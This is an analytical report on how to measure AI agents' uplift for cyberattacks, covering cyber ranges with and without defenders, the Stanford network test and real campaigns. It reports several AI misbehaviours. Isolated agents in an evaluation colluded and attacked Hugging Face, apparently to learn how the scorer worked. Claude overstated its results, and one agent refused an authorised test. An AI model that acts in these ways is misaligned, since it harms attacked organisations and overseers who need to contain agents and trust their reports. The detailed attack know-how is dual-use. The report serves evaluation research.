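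The source-code review produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort them, so the review needed the most human time overall, even though it needed the least at the start. A scale of assistance that covers only what people do before and during a run would leave out this work. The sorting matters for uplift because a novice couldn't do it and might waste days on false leads. An agent that tests its own findings on the live system would prevent most of that waste.

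### Whether a score without guidance is a floor

Testers often call a result a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the usual argument, that a system completing a task certainly has at least that capability, though it is unclear how far the capability carries over to other settings. AISI gave a further reason for calling its Zero Energy results a floor. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI saw unfamiliar behaviour that led it to believe the models' capabilities likely exceed what it had reported.

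This is reasonable to accept for a skilled operator, because he can always leave the agent alone. If he knows when to do that, his best result on the same target can't be worse than the agent's result without guidance. He can also do better, as the developers in Tang and colleagues' competition did when they gave their agent occasional advice.

The argument fails for an operator who can't tell when not to interfere, like many of the novices in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues. A goal-only score is a reasonable estimate for a novice who starts the agent and walks away, but it may be too high for one who keeps interfering. For novices and experts alike, the score is not a lower bound if they can't supply the foothold, tools and model without safeguards that the test provided.

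Even a valid floor can be too low to be useful. Consider two invented agents attempting the same attack:

| Help | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 30% | 0% |
| Hints | 35% | 40% |
| Steering by an expert | 40% | 90% |

A test that supplied only the goal would rank A as more dangerous than B. That ranking is right for a novice who could never succeed alone, since A raises his chance of success by 30 percentage points and B doesn't raise it at all. But a professional who succeeds half the time alone has no reason to use A, while B raises his chance by 40 points, possibly because B has just one weakness and he knows how to work around it.

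Testers could deal with this by reporting success as a curve against help. If S(h) is the success rate with an AI system at assistance level h, and B(h) is the success rate of the same person with the same help but no AI system, then

uplift at level h = S(h) − B(h).

Uplift also depends on how well a person would do with the same help but no AI, which is easy to overlook. Someone who receives a rough plan of the network, or half the code for an attack, may not need an AI system to finish. An agent's success with solver code can therefore represent little uplift, because a competent person with that code would also have succeeded.

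To draw the curve, a tester would first give the agent only the goal. If the runs stall, the tester can usually find the stage where they stalled in the logs, add the smallest hint that gets the agent past it, and run the test again. If a model always finishes, as on Zero Energy, more guidance can't raise the success rate, so it makes more sense to reduce help by starting the agent outside the network or removing some of its tools. Ten runs at each of five levels would cost about $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, not counting the time spent writing hints or steers.

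That person should not be the range's designer, who knows which route works and could give the agent hints that no real attacker would have. A specialist who has never seen the network would sometimes send the agent the wrong way, and a realistic estimate of what a skilled operator can achieve with the agent has to include those mistakes.

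## Whether completing a test attack predicts success against real targets

Most cyber ranges have no defenders, so an agent can try one approach after another and set off alarms without consequence. Sceptics of agent tests think this is the tests' main flaw. Success on such a range shows that an agent can carry out the stages of an attack, but not that it would keep its access to a defended network long enough to finish.

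The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in April 2026 that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. It planned to simulate networks with both intruder-detection software and a real-time response to intruders. Its later test range, Zero Energy, had the software but not the response. Sperisen and colleagues at RAND concluded that evaluations should include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warned that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

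### What defenders change

The simplest effect of a defender is to end the run. Suppose that in each hour there is a fixed chance d that someone notices the agent and disconnects it. If c is the agent's completion rate without defenders and t is the number of hours it needs, then

P(success) = c × (1 − d)ᵗ

Both Astra models finished every completed run on Zero Energy, so c is close to 1 for each. Applying the formula to their run times gives very different results:

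| Chance of disconnection per hour | GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run (5.3 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra, median run (15.4 hours) | GPT-6 Astra, median run (42.6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 10% | 57% | 20% | 1% |

With a 5% chance of detection each hour, the newer model would succeed about four times as often as the older one, although both got the same score on the undefended range. The hourly rates are invented, and a real security team's chance of noticing an intruder would depend on what the intruder did.

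That variation matters because agents rely on trial and error, and on a monitored network each retry risks detection. If every extra attempt had a 2% chance of alerting someone who then acted, an agent that made 50 of them would escape notice only 36% of the time. It might do better if it were instructed to be careful, since an agent has little reason to be quiet on a range that doesn't penalise noise. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short challenges at least once, which is some evidence that current models have the relevant skills. The challenges cover evasion, network attacks and finding software flaws. But getting past a detection tool in a short exercise is much easier than staying hidden from people for 15 hours.

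Defenders also have to act on an alert before the attack finishes. If a company took a day to investigate, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would be over before anyone intervened, while GPT-6 Astra's would still be in progress. A faster agent can therefore succeed against a defender who would have stopped a slower one, even if it is no better at avoiding detection.

Defenders can also mislead an agent. *AgentTrap* (2026) points out that an agent must infer the state of its target mainly from the responses it receives, and may fail to recognise a trap. The defender controls some of those responses and can plant decoy machines or files that waste the intruder's time or reveal its presence. Decoys fool people too, so they put an agent at a disadvantage only if it falls for them more often than a human attacker would.

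### Ranges with AI defenders

A few researchers have already put defenders into their tests, usually AI agents because they are cheaper than a security team. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker on two simulated networks, with 60 minutes for each session. They then repeated the attack with Opus 4.6 as the defender in several arrangements. The attacker captured the following numbers of flags:

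| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defender on every machine | One defender controlling all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A defender on a single machine achieved little because the attacker went around it, but a defender with control of the whole network stopped the attack completely and cost less than $3 in each case.

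These results show that an attack score from a test without defenders can fall sharply once somebody responds, but they probably exaggerate how well a real company would defend itself. On the larger network, the successful defenders used rules so strict that every server became unreachable, which would have halted a real company's business along with the attack.

In an earlier study, the result depended on how strictly defensive success was defined. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests between two AI teams, each with one attacking agent and one defending agent. Defenders repaired at least one flaw in 54% of cases, while attackers gained access in 28%, a statistically significant difference. Defenders made a repair and kept their service fully available in only 24% of cases, and they also kept the attacker out in only 15%. Under either of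 these stricter standards, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. The contests lasted 15 minutes and used Claude Sonnet 4, so the percentages are out of date, but the stricter standards are closer to what a company needs.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested two more realistic exercises from a company that supplies ranges to military and government clients. In one, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when Opus 4.6 defended them. In the other, which modelled a corporate network, Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model defending the same corporate network noticed the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6, yet lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Its early detection didn't help because it hadn't replaced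 the compromised passwords and had locked itself out.

The defenders had network plans, administrative passwords and access to monitoring tools. A real security team would have most of these too, but in the two realistic exercises the defenders also got a 30-minute head start on an attack that was certain to come. Several of the researchers work for companies that develop security agents or supply ranges, so independent replication would be useful.

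Another problem with measuring attackers against AI defenders is that if both improve at the same rate, the attacker's score will stay flat while organisations with no AI defender become steadily easier to attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see it as an advantage that the two improve together, because this keeps the test from becoming too easy. Testers could avoid the problem by keeping one older defender unchanged and reporting results against both it and the newest defender.

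### The NCSC's reading of Zero Energy

The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also said the results don't "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team". However, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

Both statements can be true because organisations differ in how well they are defended, so the lack of a security team in Zero Energy matters more for some targets than for others. It makes the range far too easy to predict success against a bank with analysts on duty all night. But a small firm whose alerts go to an inbox that nobody checks at weekends has no such team either, and may also have weaker technical protection than the range.

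Haigh's advice fits this reading. According to Help Net Security, he told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to monitor continuously for signs of compromise. Zero Energy left out two steps that a real attack requires. According to AISI, quoted by Mathur, a real attacker must turn the model's ability into initial access and then "avoid or outpace" whoever is monitoring the network.

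### A live university network

Testing on a real network avoids some of the artificiality of a cyber range. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested people and agents on Stanford University's computer science networks, which contain about 8,000 machines. With the university's permission, ten security professionals looked for flaws for up to ten hours each, starting with an ordinary student's access. The researchers gave the same task to six existing agents and to ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built.

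In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a list of tasks and hands them to other agents, which can work in parallel. A separate module checks their findings before submission. The researchers ran one version with GPT-5 in every role. The other used a mixture of models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the agents under it. They scored each participant with the formula

total score = Σ (technical complexity + severity)

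summed over that participant's valid findings. Severity was worth 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for a finding that was merely informative. Technical complexity combined how hard the flaw was to detect with how hard it was to exploit. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it received the detection points, minus a fifth of the exploitation points. If both parts were worth 5, exploiting the flaw earned 10 points and confirming it earned 4.

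| Rank of 15 | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The other three existing agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled early on.

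The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. But a score that adds up many findings measures a security audit better than it measures an attack. An intruder may need only one serious flaw, and all ten professionals found at least one that gave control of a system. By that standard, the highest- and lowest-ranked professionals did almost equally well.

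False positives were a clear weakness of the agents. Almost half the submissions from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were wrong, while eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in when the site had only sent it back to the login page. Such mistakes waste an attacker's time, and on a defended network they could also draw defenders' attention. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a critical flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But it exploited an older server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers wouldn't open its page.

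The study's headline cost comparison needs correcting because its ARTEMIS figure is for a version that came seventh. Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The study is well known for the version that came second, which cost $59 an hour and so saved almost nothing on labour, though model prices have changed since and the agent can work through the night.

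The test on this real network also lacked real defenders, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. In *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, Jones (2025), one of the researchers, describes the network as hardened and says the agent worked "without human oversight". According to the paper, however, a researcher watched every agent session and could stop it at any time, although nobody guided the agent's work. The study is good evidence that agents can find and exploit serious flaws amid the clutter of a working network. It doesn't show how far any participant, human or AI, would have got if the IT staff had treated them as intruders. It also doesn't measure uplift, because none of the professionals worked with ARTEMIS.

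### Attacks on real organisations

Real attacks face defenders, which tests leave out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built a system around Claude Code and directed it at about 30 organisations. Anthropic says that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

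People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. They chose the targets and decided when to move from gathering information to attacking, whether to use stolen logins to go further, and which data to take. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes reported obtaining logins that didn't work, much as ARTEMIS did a few months earlier.

The campaign shows that an agent could carry out most stages of an attack against organisations that had their normal defences and had not agreed to a test. No cyber range can show this. The campaign is much weaker evidence of uplift, because a state-backed group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, and nobody knows how often it would have succeeded. The account comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and it covers a campaign that the company caught.

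The 80 to 90% figure describes the share of the work the system did, not the chance of success. If the human decisions were essential, a novice who couldn't make them might have achieved nothing with the same system. For a skilled group, the figure suggests an increase in scale. If it refers to working time, people spent 10 to 20% of the time they would have needed alone, so the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns.

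In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with no human attacker involved. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

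This incident provides stronger evidence than the Stanford study does that agents can succeed outside a range, because the target's staff had no warning and no reason to let the agents through. But it was one success, and there is no count of similar attempts that failed. It also involved hundreds of agents running on a leading developer's computers, which few criminals could match. Nobody had asked for the attack, so there is no operator whose chances with and without AI could be compared. Like the out-of-scope actions in AISI's own tests, the incident is better evidence about the control of AI systems than about uplift. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called such events in general "a serious reminder" of the risks, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*.

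### How tests can understate the risk

So far the errors have mostly made agents look more dangerous than they are, but tests can also understate the danger, and a weak scaffold is one common reason. On the Cybench tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. CyAgent stopped in under two hours, while ARTEMIS could keep track of a long investigation, which short tasks don't require. This plausibly explains the gap, although each network score comes from a single run, so the exact ratio means little. A developer who had tested GPT-5 only on Cybench might have concluded that the scaffold hardly mattered.

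The scaffold also affected refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task in Claude Code but not in ARTEMIS, even though, according to Jones, the researchers hadn't used any special method to get around its safeguards. A tester who used only Claude Code would have missed what the model did in ARTEMIS.

Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint. They concluded that it struggled more with recognising where to look than with carrying out the attack. A skilled operator could supply that direction. Low token budgets can also hide what recent models can do. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI may have slightly underestimated open-weight models because it had not tuned its setup for them.

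Test results can also mislead because a range has only one network, while an attacker can choose among thousands. Suppose an agent succeeds 0.5% of the time against 950 well-run companies and 40% of the time against 50 poorly secured ones. If it attacked each company once, it would break into about 25, including about 20 of the poorly secured ones. A tester who built a faithful copy of a typical company would measure a 0.5% success rate and predict only about 5 break-ins across all 1,000 companies. An attacker who could identify the poorly secured companies in advance would need only 50 attempts to break into about 20 of them.

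Adding defenders to a range doesn't fix this, and could make it worse if testers model every target on an organisation with an excellent security team. It would be more informative to run the same agent against several versions of a network, from one that nobody watches to one with a skilled team on duty. An estimate of how many real organisations resemble each version could then turn the results into an expected number of successful attacks:

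expected successes = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + … + Nₖpₖ

where each N is the number of attempts against one kind of organisation and each p is the agent's success rate there. Testers can measure the success rates. The numbers have to come from surveys of how organisations protect themselves and from evidence about whom attackers choose.

Even this sum leaves out how the attacks in a large campaign affect one another. The more organisations an attacker tries, the more likely one of them is to notice and warn the others. The developer of a closed model can also detect the activity and close the accounts, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, which stops the attacks on every target at once. No range includes this defence, and it doesn't work against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computers.
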